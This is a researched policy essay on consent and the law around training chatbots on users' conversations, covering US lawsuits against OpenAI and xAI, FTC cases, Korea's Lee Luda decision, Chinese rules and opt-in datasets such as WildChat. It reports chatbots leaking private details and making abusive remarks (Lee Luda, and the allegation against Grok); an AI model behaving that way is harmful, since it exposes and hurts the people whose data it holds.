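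Ownership gives the tenant from the earlier example less control than she might expect. If her letter is original enough for copyright, she can publish it and object when a stranger copies it. She can't use her ownership to stop OpenAI from training on it, because she has given permission. Copyright also doesn't protect the facts in the letter, such as the amount her landlord owes. She also promises that she has all the rights needed to submit her prompts, so if she pastes in an email from her landlord, she takes responsibility for sharing it.

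OpenAI promises in its contract with business customers, the *Business terms*, not to train on their data by default. No federal law requires OpenAI to treat these customers differently from other users. Companies with secrets to protect can switch to another provider, while someone on a free account has much less bargaining power.

The consumer terms also make it hard to sue. Users agree to settle most disputes in individual private arbitration and give up the right to join a class action. OpenAI limits its liability, as far as the law allows, to the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Few lawyers would take a case worth $100. Users can reject arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, but they would have to read the terms to learn this.

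### When does a notice bind the user?

These terms matter only if the user has agreed to them. American courts look for reasonable notice and some act that shows agreement. FKKS's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a law firm's post from May 2026, describes four kinds of online contract in California:

- a browsewrap, where a site treats mere browsing as agreement;
- a sign-in wrap, where a sign-up screen links to the terms but has no separate box to tick;
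- a clickwrap, where the user clicks "I agree";
- a scrollwrap, where the user must scroll through the whole text before clicking.

Browsewraps are the least likely to hold up in court. A line at the bottom of ChatGPT's home page told people that by messaging the chatbot they agreed to the terms. FKKS classes this as a sign-in wrap but thinks it may be no more enforceable than a browsewrap, since a person can send a message without looking down at the line.

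A court rejected a similar arrangement in August 2026. Austin Skaggs had sued xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok disclosed his private information, and xAI tried to use its terms to move the case to Texas. Goldman explains in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that the judge found Skaggs should have expected some terms, because he chose to open an account and used it repeatedly for sensitive questions. But the notice was in pale text near the bottom of the sign-up screen, below a line for people who already had accounts, and a new user had no reason to read past that line. On the chat page, a large empty space separated the notice from the box where users typed.

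The ruling matters to users even though it did not decide whether xAI had violated anyone's privacy. A company that can't enforce its terms loses the arbitration clause in them and may lose the argument that users consented by accepting them. Users still have to find a law that the company broke, and few American laws cover a company training on its own records.

Courts do enforce clearer agreements. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that in September 2026 a California federal judge dismissed a suit over Meta's alleged collection of voice data because the user had agreed at sign-up to the use of his personal data. xAI could fix its problem by moving a sentence and making it brighter, or by adding a checkbox. Users would then have legally agreed, though they might understand no more about training than before.

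### Deception and quiet changes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as promising not to train on chats and then doing so. Users can't sue under the law that bans these practices, so they depend on the agency to act.

In a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*, the FTC warned companies against quietly changing their terms. The agency said a company may break the law if it starts using consumers' data for AI training and reveals this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC Warns Quietly Changing Privacy Policies May Be an Unfair or Deceptive*, 2024). Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) traces the idea to a case two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, which sold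 the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The FTC had accused the company of changing its privacy policy, without telling customers, so that it could share their data.

The post was never a binding rule. In 2025 the FTC removed several other posts about AI from the same period, so the warning is a poor guide to what the present commission would do. The ban on deception and the Gateway case don't depend on the post, but Gateway ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

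The warning also covers only changes that a company hides and applies to data it already has. Anthropic's switch to training by default in August 2025 was a large change, but the company announced it and let users refuse. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice before any change to its terms that seriously disadvantages users. That promise may not cover its privacy policy, which describes how it keeps and discloses chats, because OpenAI states that the policy is not part of the terms.

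A company that reserves the right to change all its terms without notice can lose in court when it tries to enforce them. Goldman reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause on a website where tenants paid rent. The company could rewrite the terms at any time, and tenants accepted the new version by visiting the site. The majority decided that the company had promised nothing. OpenAI's 30-day notice makes its terms harder to attack on this ground.

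### Alexa, Ring and the deletion of models

In the United States, the law protects children under 13 more strongly than other users. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data, and forbids them from keeping the data longer than reasonably necessary. It covers services for children and general-audience services that know they are collecting data from a child.

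In May 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking this law with Alexa, its voice assistant. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon kept their recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and according to the complaint, it sometimes kept the written transcripts even after such a request. Amazon said it kept recordings partly to improve its speech recognition. That gave it a motive to keep children's recordings, because children speak differently from adults and a system trained on adult speech will get their words wrong.

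Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement required it to delete children's inactive profiles and barred it from creating or improving its products with voice data that people had asked it to delete. It did not require Amazon to delete the speech models it had already trained.

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models in other cases. The first case concerning consumer AI was against Everalbum, a photo storage company, in 2021. Everalbum had told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. It had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC made it delete the photos from deactivated accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos. A similar order followed in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that had collected children's data without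 proper consent from parents.

The case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, also from May 2023, is the closest to the human review of chats. The FTC alleged that employees and contractors could watch customers' private videos, and that Ring used the videos to train algorithms without consent. The agency did not accept the mention of "product improvement and development" in Ring's terms as adequate notice. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete models derived from the videos it had improperly reviewed. OpenAI's permission to "improve" its services is similarly general, but OpenAI has a better defense than Ring had because it offers an opt-out and a help page about human access.

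Ordering a company to delete a model is a powerful threat because it takes away the profit from breaking the rules, but it would be much harder to impose on a company like OpenAI. Everalbum's models did one job and were trained largely on its customers' pictures. A chatbot trained on trillions of words of web text and a comparatively small number of mishandled chats would be far more expensive to destroy, so a judge or regulator would probably look for a narrower remedy, such as deleting the reward model.

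### Rights under state law

State laws fill some of the gap. California's privacy act lets residents ask what data a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop the company from selling it. It gives them no general right to stop a company from training its own models on their chats, so the switch in ChatGPT's settings that turns off training goes beyond what the state provides. OpenAI tells American users that their rights to access, correct or delete data may depend on where they live.

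A 2024 amendment to California's law clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. If ChatGPT could recite the tenant's phone number, she would have a better argument that her right to deletion extends to the model. The amendment doesn't help her if the model kept no details about her. Californians can sue under the privacy act only after certain data breaches, and for other violations they have to complain to the state.

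### The case over human review

Two users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on 16 September 2026, two days after the report on Project Lily, in which contractors grade real ChatGPT conversations. According to Law360, the plaintiffs allege that outside companies review conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled them about how private their chats were.

OpenAI's arguments in another case suggest how it may defend itself. Amargo Couture, a Californian who asked ChatGPT about her health and finances, claims that the company passed information about her queries to Meta and Google. PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google* reports that her complaint cites federal and California laws against intercepting private communications. In August, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that all the claims fail "because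 she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

This is a serious defence, because a person who agrees to an interception usually can't sue over it. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026), OpenAI also argues that its policies allow it to send prompts on any subject to vendors. Couture responds that the company's own marketing called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally". A company that invites people to discuss their health may find it harder to persuade a court that they should have expected others to receive what they wrote.

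The defence may apply less well to human review. In its May 2026 privacy policy, OpenAI tells American users that it discloses personal data to service providers. Its long list of examples, from cloud hosting to payment processing, does not include people who read and grade conversations. The list isn't meant to be complete, and reviewers could count as service providers, but an ordinary reader would probably think of computers storing a chat rather than a stranger grading it. Users would have a much weaker case if OpenAI could show that they had read its help page.

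The judge in Couture's case tentatively scheduled a 2 November 2026 hearing on OpenAI's motion. The latest reports on both cases describe filings, not rulings.

Interception laws attract lawyers because the potential damages are large. In a similar suit, a user named Lim demanded $5,000 per violation or three times her actual damages (Top Class Actions, 2026). At $5,000 per violation, one violation for each of a million users would come to $5 billion. Lim withdrew her suit eight days after filing but kept the right to file again, according to p4sc4l's *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*.

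Users also have to show what happened to their data. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit that accused Google of using its Gemini assistant to track private messages. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the plaintiffs gave too few specifics about what data Google accessed or about future harm, though they may try again. People whose chats were used for training without their knowledge would struggle to meet the same requirement, because only the company knows which conversations it used.

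### Can a child agree to ChatGPT's terms?

*Doe v. OpenAI*, filed on 13 October 2026, is the most direct challenge to the contract. A mother in Hawaii sued on behalf of two children aged 12 and 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI collected sensitive data from millions of children and trained on that data without valid consent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) gives the fullest account of the complaint.

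OpenAI requires users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. According to the complaint, children only have to give a name, say that they are old enough and click "Continue", and OpenAI never contacts the parents. The plaintiffs rely on two California laws. Under the first, a child's claim that a parent has agreed doesn't count as the parent's consent. The second bars children from making certain contracts, including contracts about personal property that isn't in their possession. The plaintiffs say this includes a child's data once OpenAI holds them.

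Most contracts with minors are voidable, which means they stand until the child cancels them, whereas a void contract has no legal effect from the start. If the terms are void, the arbitration clause and the ban on class actions do not bind any child who clicked "Continue", including those who lied about their age.

OpenAI had not answered the complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it, but an earlier decision helps its case. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument from teenagers whose names and pictures Facebook had shown in advertisements. The court held that Facebook's terms were not void, and added that the teenagers' continued use of the site showed they did not want to cancel the contract. That decision is not binding precedent, and uploading private conversations differs from appearing in an advertisement, so the new argument could still succeed, though it would have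 to overcome the usual rule.

Besides damages, the plaintiffs ask for a share of OpenAI, or its cash value, in proportion to the number of tokens each child supplied. They compare OpenAI to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and should pay for the wine. The comparison shows why returning the data would not be enough, but children's chats are a smaller part of a chatbot than grapes are of wine.

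If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, as the complaint claims, and user conversations account for 1% of its value and children for 5% of those conversations, the children's share would be $500 million. The 1% is invented, and nobody outside the company has the information to replace it with a real figure. Counting tokens wouldn't measure the value of the conversations either, since a short correction may be worth more to a developer than a long, ordinary essay.

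Eight states sued OpenAI separately the next day. They mainly accuse it of making false claims about safety, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent. The states never signed an arbitration clause, so their cases may reach the question of consent sooner than the class actions.

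### Lee Luda and the Korean regulator

Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It had the persona of a 20-year-old student, and about 750,000 people talked to it within three weeks. It then made abusive remarks about minorities. Some of its replies seemed to contain real people's names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

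Lee Luda's replies sounded natural because real people had written them. Scatter Lab, the company that made Lee Luda, also ran an app called Science of Love. Users who wanted to know how someone felt about them uploaded their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, and the app looked for signs of affection. Scatter Lab used these conversations, and others from a related app, to make Lee Luda.

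South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found in April 2021 that Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot, Lee Luda, on about 9.4 billion sentences from around 600,000 users without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The company had also built a store of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. Lee Luda selected its replies from this store instead of composing them, so it could repeat a private message word for word even if the model had not memorised it.

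Scatter Lab argued that users had consented by logging in, since the apps' privacy policies mentioned the development of new services. The commission rejected this because someone who uploads a quarrel with her boyfriend to find out whether he loves her has no reason to expect that a chatbot will later use her words with strangers. The Italian regulator applied similar reasoning to OpenAI's phrase about improving its services.

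Korean law allows companies to use data without consent for scientific research, including commercial research, if they first pseudonymise the data by replacing details that would identify someone. This could have given Scatter Lab a defence, but it had left those details in the training data. It had also published some of the messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, without removing all the identifying details.

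The commission found several other violations. Scatter Lab had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's consent. It had handled information about people's sex lives without asking for the separate consent that the law requires. It had also kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. The penalties came to 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, or about 15 cents for each user whose messages the company had used.

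Each conversation also included messages from someone other than the user. A boyfriend, for example, may have written half of them without installing Science of Love, reading its policy or logging in. The decision did little for him because the violations mostly concerned the apps' own users. Korean law lets people in his position ask a company where it got their data and demand that it stop using the data, but he would first have to suspect that his girlfriend had uploaded their messages.

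Some users also sued for damages. In June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to compensate 93 of the 246 plaintiffs:

| What the company had misused | Number of people | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 26 | 100,000 won |
| Sensitive information | 23 | 300,000 won |
| Both | 44 | 400,000 won |

The payments were small, at roughly $75 to $300 each and 27.1 million won in total, but they show that a court can set damages for this kind of misuse without working out what each message contributed to the chatbot. Most of the 600,000 users never sued. If all of them had received the lowest amount, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, nearly 600 times its fine.

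The commission has since been more lenient with ordinary chatbots. After reviewing OpenAI, Google and other developers in 2024, it recommended that they tell users clearly when people review their prompts and make deletion easy to find. In 2025 it found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used Korean users' prompts for training without giving them a way to refuse, and DeepSeek then added one. The commission therefore got users an opt-out, although the Lee Luda decision might have suggested that it would require an opt-in. The cases differ because DeepSeek's users had written their messages to a chatbot, while the people in the Lee Luda case had written theirs to their partners.

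### China's rules on training

China regulates chatbots through its 2021 Personal Information Protection Law and a series of narrower rules. The law has no equivalent to "legitimate interests", a legal ground for using personal data in Europe. A company that wants to train on identifiable chats usually needs consent, because it can't easily argue that it must train on a conversation to provide the service. For sensitive information, such as health or finances, it needs consent separate from any general agreement.

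China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to have consent or another lawful basis for any personal information in their training data. Developers may not collect unnecessary personal information from users or unlawfully keep prompts that reveal who wrote them. They must also respond to users' requests to access, correct or delete their personal information.

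Under a more practical technical document published in 2024, developers that train on users' prompts should keep a record of users' authorisation and offer a convenient way to turn training off. The switch should be no more than four clicks from the main screen, and the developer should tell users prominently that it collects their prompts and how to stop it. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. These documents are not laws, but regulators use such standards when they assess a chatbot before its public release, so developers have good reason to follow them.

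The four-click requirement is unusually specific, but the duty to tell users prominently that they can refuse probably matters more, since many don't know they can.

The newest rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in draft in December 2025, cover chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with users. The draft barred providers from training on users' interactions or sensitive information unless the user gave separate consent or another law allowed it. For minors, it required a guardian's consent. It also let users delete their chat histories and let guardians ask providers to delete a child's.

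The final measures followed in 2026. The 2021 law already requires separate consent for sensitive information, but the protection of ordinary conversations depends on how closely the measures follow the draft. Under the draft's wording, a companion app could not leave training on by default and rely on a switch in the settings. That would be stricter than Europe's rule for the conversations in which people may reveal the most.

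These protections restrict companies much more than they restrict the state. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that finds a user doing something illegal with its chatbot must keep records and report the activity to the authorities. A Chinese user may therefore have a strong right to keep her chats out of a training set but very little power to keep them from the government.

### What a user can demand

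| | United States | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company must not mislead users; California also requires a full privacy policy | The purpose must be clear enough for users to expect it | Users must learn how the company uses their data; technical guidance calls for a prominent notice about training |
| Refusal | Usually only what the company offers, except for young children | Consent for unexpected uses, with an exception for pseudonymised research data | Consent in most cases, and separate consent for sensitive information |
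| Deletion | Stored data in some states; the FTC can order a company to delete a model | Stored data, on request | Stored data, on request or after consent ends |
| Money | Potentially large sums under interception laws, if the terms don't prevent a suit | Damages; 100,000 to 400,000 won each in the Lee Luda case | Damages, unless the company proves that it was not at fault |

On paper, China gives users the strongest right to refuse. American users have the best chance of a large payment but are much more likely to get nothing, because one well-placed line on a sign-up page can send their claims to arbitration. Korean users have won the clearest decision about training a chatbot on private messages, but the amounts were small enough that a large developer could treat them as a business expense.

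Deletion is the weakest of the four demands in all three countries. A user can often have a stored conversation erased, but she has no established right to make a company retrain a model without it. Chinese law comes closest to addressing this problem. If deletion is technically too difficult, the company must stop using the data except to store and protect it. The law leaves open whether running a model counts as using the chats it was trained on.

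The Korean plaintiffs also had evidence that most contributors lack, because the regulator had already investigated Scatter Lab and established which apps the messages came from, how many there were and what the company had done with them. The Americans suing OpenAI have the company's policies and a leaked account of human review. If their cases survive the arguments about consent and arbitration, they may be able to demand internal records, which could show for the first time how many conversations OpenAI used and whose they were.

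## Can conversations be collected with informed consent?

Several research projects have openly asked people for their conversations with chatbots, and the largest have collected millions of messages. Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, describe good consent as voluntary, informed, specific, reversible and not burdensome to give. Their subject was voice assistants, but the same criteria suit chatbots. The projects mostly explained well what they were asking people for. They were worse at letting people withdraw consent, largely because most of them published the conversations.

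### BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website on 5 August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) said plainly that they wanted the public's conversations. They argued that paying people to chat would not produce enough data, and that paid workers might not talk about what real users cared about. They planned to train later versions of the chatbot on the conversations and to publish the conversations for other researchers.

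Only adults in the United States could take part. Visitors first saw a page describing the research, and had to accept terms that allowed Meta to release selected conversations. They also agreed not to mention names, addresses, emails or phone numbers. During the chat, a box labelled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research" was ticked by default, and users could untick it for any conversation they wanted to keep out. Users therefore opted in to the project but had to opt out of sharing each conversation. A banner also reminded them that the chatbot had faults and that their feedback could help to fix them.

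Users could give each of the chatbot's messages a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, a menu let them mark the message as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or bad for some other reason. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that users shared more than 353,000 conversations, with 6.2 million messages. In the first three and a half months, 31% of users gave at least one rating, and they rated about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages. Users of Google's internal coding chatbot rated 0.6% of exchanges. People may give more feedback when they know a chatbot exists to collect it, though the two products differed in many other ways.

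Despite this openness, people sent abuse or tried to provoke the chatbot in roughly 30% of conversations. Paid reviewers rated 75% of users' messages as good in the ordinary conversations, but only 45% in the hostile ones. Many people wanted to argue about politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive. An earlier trial, which recruited users through a small advertising campaign, had attracted far less of this, so publicity around the launch may have contributed.

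Meta dealt with these users in two ways. During chats, a safety filter checked both sides' messages, and the chatbot changed the subject if the filter flagged one. Before training, the researchers looked for unreliable people as well as unreliable messages, since someone who gives one false rating will probably give more. They trained a model on part of the ratings, used it to predict the rest, and discarded a user's feedback if that user's ratings disagreed with the predictions too often.

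Shuster and colleagues tested several methods for reducing the effect of trolls on training, using a benchmark in which half the contributors were trolls. Ordinary training produced an error rate of 31%. The best method, which used information about both the user and the individual message, reduced it to 12%, compared with 8% when the researchers used hand-picked labels to remove every troll. When there were no trolls, the method raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%. But it works only if the developer can tell which messages came from the same person, which limits how anonymous contributors can be.

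### Did the conversations improve the next model?

A small version of the chatbot barely improved when Xu and colleagues added all of the chatbot's messages to its training data, and it got worse when they added the users' messages. They therefore needed a way to separate good replies from bad ones.

They therefore trained a reward model to judge replies. It was 80.7% accurate when trained only on users' 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, 88.8% when trained instead on about 23,000 judgments from paid workers, and 89.2% when trained on both after they filtered out unreliable users. A paid worker's judgment thus seems to have been as useful as several ratings from the public. However, the comparison favours the paid workers, because paid workers also supplied the correct answers in the test.

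The researchers used the reward model to label the chatbot's replies, then trained the chatbot to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. After three rounds, they had BlenderBot 3x. In conversations that the team had judged safe, paid reviewers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Members of the public gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of the new model's messages, up from 2.12%, and a thumbs down to 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

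The improvement came from the shared conversations, paid judgments and a new training method. The public's contribution was still substantial. In the tests on the small version, a reward model trained only on users' ratings produced most of the gain that the full reward model did. This is only moderate evidence, because the full reward model also scored those tests.

Training on the conversations also improved the safety filter, raising its score for finding unsafe messages in BlenderBot conversations from 51 to 98 on a 100-point scale. Some of that rise was easy to achieve because the test included messages the old filter had already missed. But the old filter had been trained on other public datasets, mostly written by paid workers, and it did much better on those than on what the public wrote.

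After removing identifying details, Meta published the conversations with the users' ratings and the paid workers' judgments. Outside researchers could therefore examine the data behind the improvement, which they can't do for ChatGPT.

### WildChat

WildChat offered people free access to chatbots, which was more valuable than a chance to help research. From April 2023, Zhao and colleagues ran two chatbots, one using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Everyone who used them had to agree to the collection and publication of their chats.

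They asked for agreement twice. The opening screen explained that the researchers might:

- collect users' messages, the chatbot's replies, and technical details of their device and connection;
- use the data for research, improving the service and developing products;
- publish the data or share them with others;
- keep the data for as long as necessary.

After users accepted, a second window appeared with the sentence "By clicking 'OK', I agree that my data may be published or shared." They had to agree to this too before they could use the chatbot.

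By May 2024 the project had collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. These contained 2,713,695 turns, each made up of a user's message and the chatbot's reply. Karnam and colleagues count 4.7 million conversations in a later version of the collection.

WildChat users' consent was very well informed, at least about publication. It was less specific, because "developing products" could cover almost anything. Zhao and colleagues describe no way for users to withdraw a conversation, and withdrawing one would have had little effect once other people had downloaded the collection.

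People revealed private information despite the clear warning. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifiers in ten languages, and replaced internet addresses with codes. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) then ran a different detector on 5,000 of the English conversations and still found personal information in more than 70% of them.

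That figure overstates the danger, because many of the names appeared in stories and may have been fictional, and the detector sometimes flagged computer code as a web address. But the researchers also found real people's email addresses, a passport number and secret keys for online services. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that a search for identifiers would not detect. Some users had also pasted in work emails naming colleagues who had not consented to the data collection.

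A user who types a passport number into a chatbot after being warned that researchers may publish the conversation probably didn't take in the warning, or overestimated how well personal details would be removed. A project can therefore ask for consent clearly, twice, and still collect conversations from people who don't fully understand what they agreed to.

The WildChat data were useful for training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the raw conversations, and it scored 6.35 out of 10 on a test of chatbot answers. Two comparable open models scored 6.13 and 6.26, while GPT-4 scored 8.99. But the small model learned to imitate replies written by OpenAI's much stronger models. A leading developer has no stronger chatbot to copy, so the users' messages would matter more to it than the replies.

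### Does free access put pressure on people to agree?

In 2023, people generally had to pay $20 a month to use GPT-4 in OpenAI's own chatbot. WildChat offered it without charge, but only to people who agreed to share their conversations. Their choice was less free than that of BlenderBot 3 users, who could untick a box to avoid sharing a conversation.

The paid model doesn't explain most of the conversations, though, since about 76% of them used GPT-3.5, which people in most countries could already use for free through ChatGPT. People also kept using GPT-3.5 from July to October 2023, when Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 service because of its cost. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some users wanted to avoid being blocked by OpenAI for breaking its rules.

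The offer probably put more pressure on people with fewer alternatives. A user in London who refused could use ChatGPT instead, but OpenAI did not offer it in Russia or China. A student in Moscow who needed help with an English essay therefore had a stronger reason to click "OK", whatever she thought of publication. Calling this coercion would go too far, because free access gave her an option she would not otherwise have had.

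A project could measure this pressure by offering some visitors the same free access whether or not they shared their conversations. If nearly everyone still shared, few people were agreeing just to get free access. BlenderBot 3's box could have provided similar evidence, but Xu and colleagues analysed only the conversations that users shared, so their figures don't show how many people unticked it.

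### Browser extensions and volunteers

ShareLM gives contributors more control than either of those projects. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that records an adult volunteer's conversations on ChatGPT and on many demo sites for other models. A banner shows when the extension is recording and has a button to pause it. The extension keeps each conversation on the volunteer's computer for 24 hours before uploading it, so the volunteer has time to reread and delete it.

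People often don't think about privacy while they are chatting, and the delay gives them time to remove a conversation afterwards. The tenant from the earlier examples could argue with the chatbot about her landlord, then remove the conversation the next morning before anyone else saw it.

Volunteers can also ask for conversations they have uploaded to be removed. The extension gives each person a random code, which they can quote to prove that a conversation is theirs without giving their name. OpenAI, by contrast, may be unable to match its de-identified copies to a user. But the same code links all of a volunteer's published conversations, so a reader who recognises the author of one can find the rest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also warn volunteers that someone has probably kept a copy of any conversation they remove after publication.

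ShareLM's weakness is its size. The collection has more than 2.3 million conversations, but that includes WildChat and other existing collections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say the extension does not yet have many users. In their trial, ten people found it easy to install, and half of them used it to rate or delete conversations. The trial can't show how many people would install it without being asked.

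An older extension, ShareGPT, gathered more than 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, about 90,000 of which became a public collection. Its users chose which conversations to share, but sharing a funny answer with someone does not mean agreeing to supply training data. Mireshghallah and colleagues criticise ShareGPT for collecting data without users' consent.

OpenAssistant recruited volunteers to help build a chatbot. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), more than 13,000 people completed over 625,000 tasks, knowing that they were contributing to a public collection. They wrote prompts, replied in the role of the assistant, and rated and ranked each other's work. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) reports that the collection contains 161,443 messages, available under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

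Each volunteer did about 48 tasks on average. The collection supplies written demonstrations and rankings, both of which OpenAI hired labellers to produce when it built InstructGPT. But because people wrote both sides of the conversations, it doesn't show how users react to a chatbot's mistakes. People inventing a prompt for a public project may also ask different things from people who need an answer.

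### Paying people for their histories

Karnam and colleagues paid ChatGPT users for conversations they had already had. They recruited 300 frequent users, who asked OpenAI for a copy of their data, as European law entitles people to do, and uploaded it to the researchers' website. About half lived in the United States. Participants received $5 for their conversations and could earn up to $12 in total by completing a survey and adding other files.

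The researchers explained the risks and obtained explicit consent. They keep the data on secure servers, do not share them, and have promised to delete them within three years of the project's end. They collected the histories to study how people use ChatGPT, not to train a chatbot, so the donors agreed to much less than WildChat's users did.

Asking for consent afterwards has a scientific advantage, because when the donors wrote their conversations, they did not know that researchers would read them. WildChat's users did know, and people often behave differently when watched. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 similarly frequent WildChat users. The donors' conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 2.6 in WildChat, and the donors had used ChatGPT over a period about twice as long.

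Being watched may explain part of that difference, but people may also have used WildChat for occasional questions and had their longer conversations elsewhere. Donors had revealed personal information in 35% of the donated conversations, often about their family and friends, who had no say in the donation.

This was the only one of the five projects to pay cash, and it was a one-off study. It paid $5 per history, which works out to about one cent for each of the 138,000 conversations.

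| Project | Size | Consent step | Payment | Withdrawal | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 353,000 conversations | Accept terms; sharing box already ticked | None | Untick the box; published copies can't be recalled | American adults; about 30% of conversations hostile |
| WildChat | 1 million conversations at first, later 4.7 million | Accept an agreement, then confirm publication | Free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | None described; published copies can't be recalled | Technically skilled users; anonymity attracts sexual and forbidden requests |
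| ShareLM | Few contributors so far | Install the extension and accept terms | None | Delete within 24 hours, or ask for removal later | People who try out new models |
| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages | Join a project described as building a public collection | None | Published copies can't be recalled | Enthusiasts; people wrote both sides |
| Histories donated to Karnam and colleagues | 138,000 conversations | Explicit consent after the conversations took place | $5 for conversations, up to $12 in total | Researchers will delete everything within three years of the project's end | Frequent users, mostly under 45 |

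### Could opt-in collection supply a leading developer?

Getting enough data is unlikely to be the main obstacle. WildChat is run by a few researchers who at one point could not afford GPT-4. It has still collected more than three times as many conversations as OpenAI replayed in its tests of unreleased models.

A large developer could do much better by inviting its own users. The donors in the 2026 study had about 460 conversations each, so if 100,000 similar people accepted the same $5, a company would get 46 million conversations for $500,000. People might want more for permanent use in training than for a study that will delete their data, but even ten times the price would come to only $5 million. A continuing scheme would also need protection against people who produce fake chats to sell, since chats are harder to fake when they must predate the offer.

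Developers can reasonably object that volunteers differ from ordinary users. For example, WildChat attracted technically skilled users, and some people came to BlenderBot 3 to insult Meta. A chatbot trained only on volunteers' conversations might serve everyone else badly.

The data that companies collect by default are not a fair sample either. They leave out people who opt out and most business customers, and the few users who rate responses have a disproportionate influence. Opt-in and default samples are both imperfect, but an opt-in scheme gives the developer some ways to improve its sample.

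A company could invite users at random instead of waiting for enthusiasts, then check how those who accept differ from those who refuse. It could also give more weight to underrepresented conversations. If health accounts for 10% of all conversations but only 5% of contributed ones, counting each contributed health conversation twice would roughly restore the balance. The company would have to count the topics of everyone's conversations to know the first figure, but it would not have to train on them.

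Weighting can't make up for kinds of conversation that nobody contributes. People with minor complaints may share conversations about their health, for example, while those with a stigmatised illness keep theirs private. Opt-in data would probably be weakest on the most sensitive subjects, where a chatbot's mistakes can do the most harm. A developer could fill some of that gap by paying doctors, counsellors and former patients to write realistic examples.

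A large set of contributed conversations can still include rare failures. A fault that occurs in one conversation in a million should appear in about 46 of 46 million contributed conversations, if it is as common among contributors as among other users. Companies can also look for dangerous faults through safety monitoring, without training a chatbot on everyone's conversations.

The best commercial evidence that a developer can compete at the top without training on users' conversations by default comes from Anthropic, which became one of the leading developers before it switched from opt-in to opt-out in 2025. Anthropic presumably switched because it expected the additional conversations to be useful, but only the company can measure how much they improved its models.

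## Is the consent that users give morally sufficient?

Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, borrows a phrase from the philosopher Heidi Hurd, who called consent "moral magic" because it can turn a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift. Companies that train on users' conversations rely on consent in the same way when they point to their terms and opt-outs. Whether that consent justifies the training depends on what counts as consent, and some critics think consent is the wrong test altogether.

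### A fair exchange?

One defence of training by default is that it is a fair exchange. Chatbots cost money to run, but most people use them for free, and in return the company learns from messages they would have written anyway. The tenant from the earlier examples gets her letter, and she can still send it after OpenAI has trained on the conversation. She also benefits from earlier users, whose complaints may have made the chatbot better at letters and whose conversations help OpenAI test new models for misbehaviour. If she dislikes the arrangement, she can turn training off and keep using the chatbot.

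Solove criticises privacy law's reliance on consent, but he accepts that many people gladly trade their data for free services, and that respecting their autonomy means leaving them some freedom to do so. Many chatbot users may be glad to make this trade. In a British survey by Malki and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of participants were only slightly concerned, or not concerned at all, about companies training on chats.

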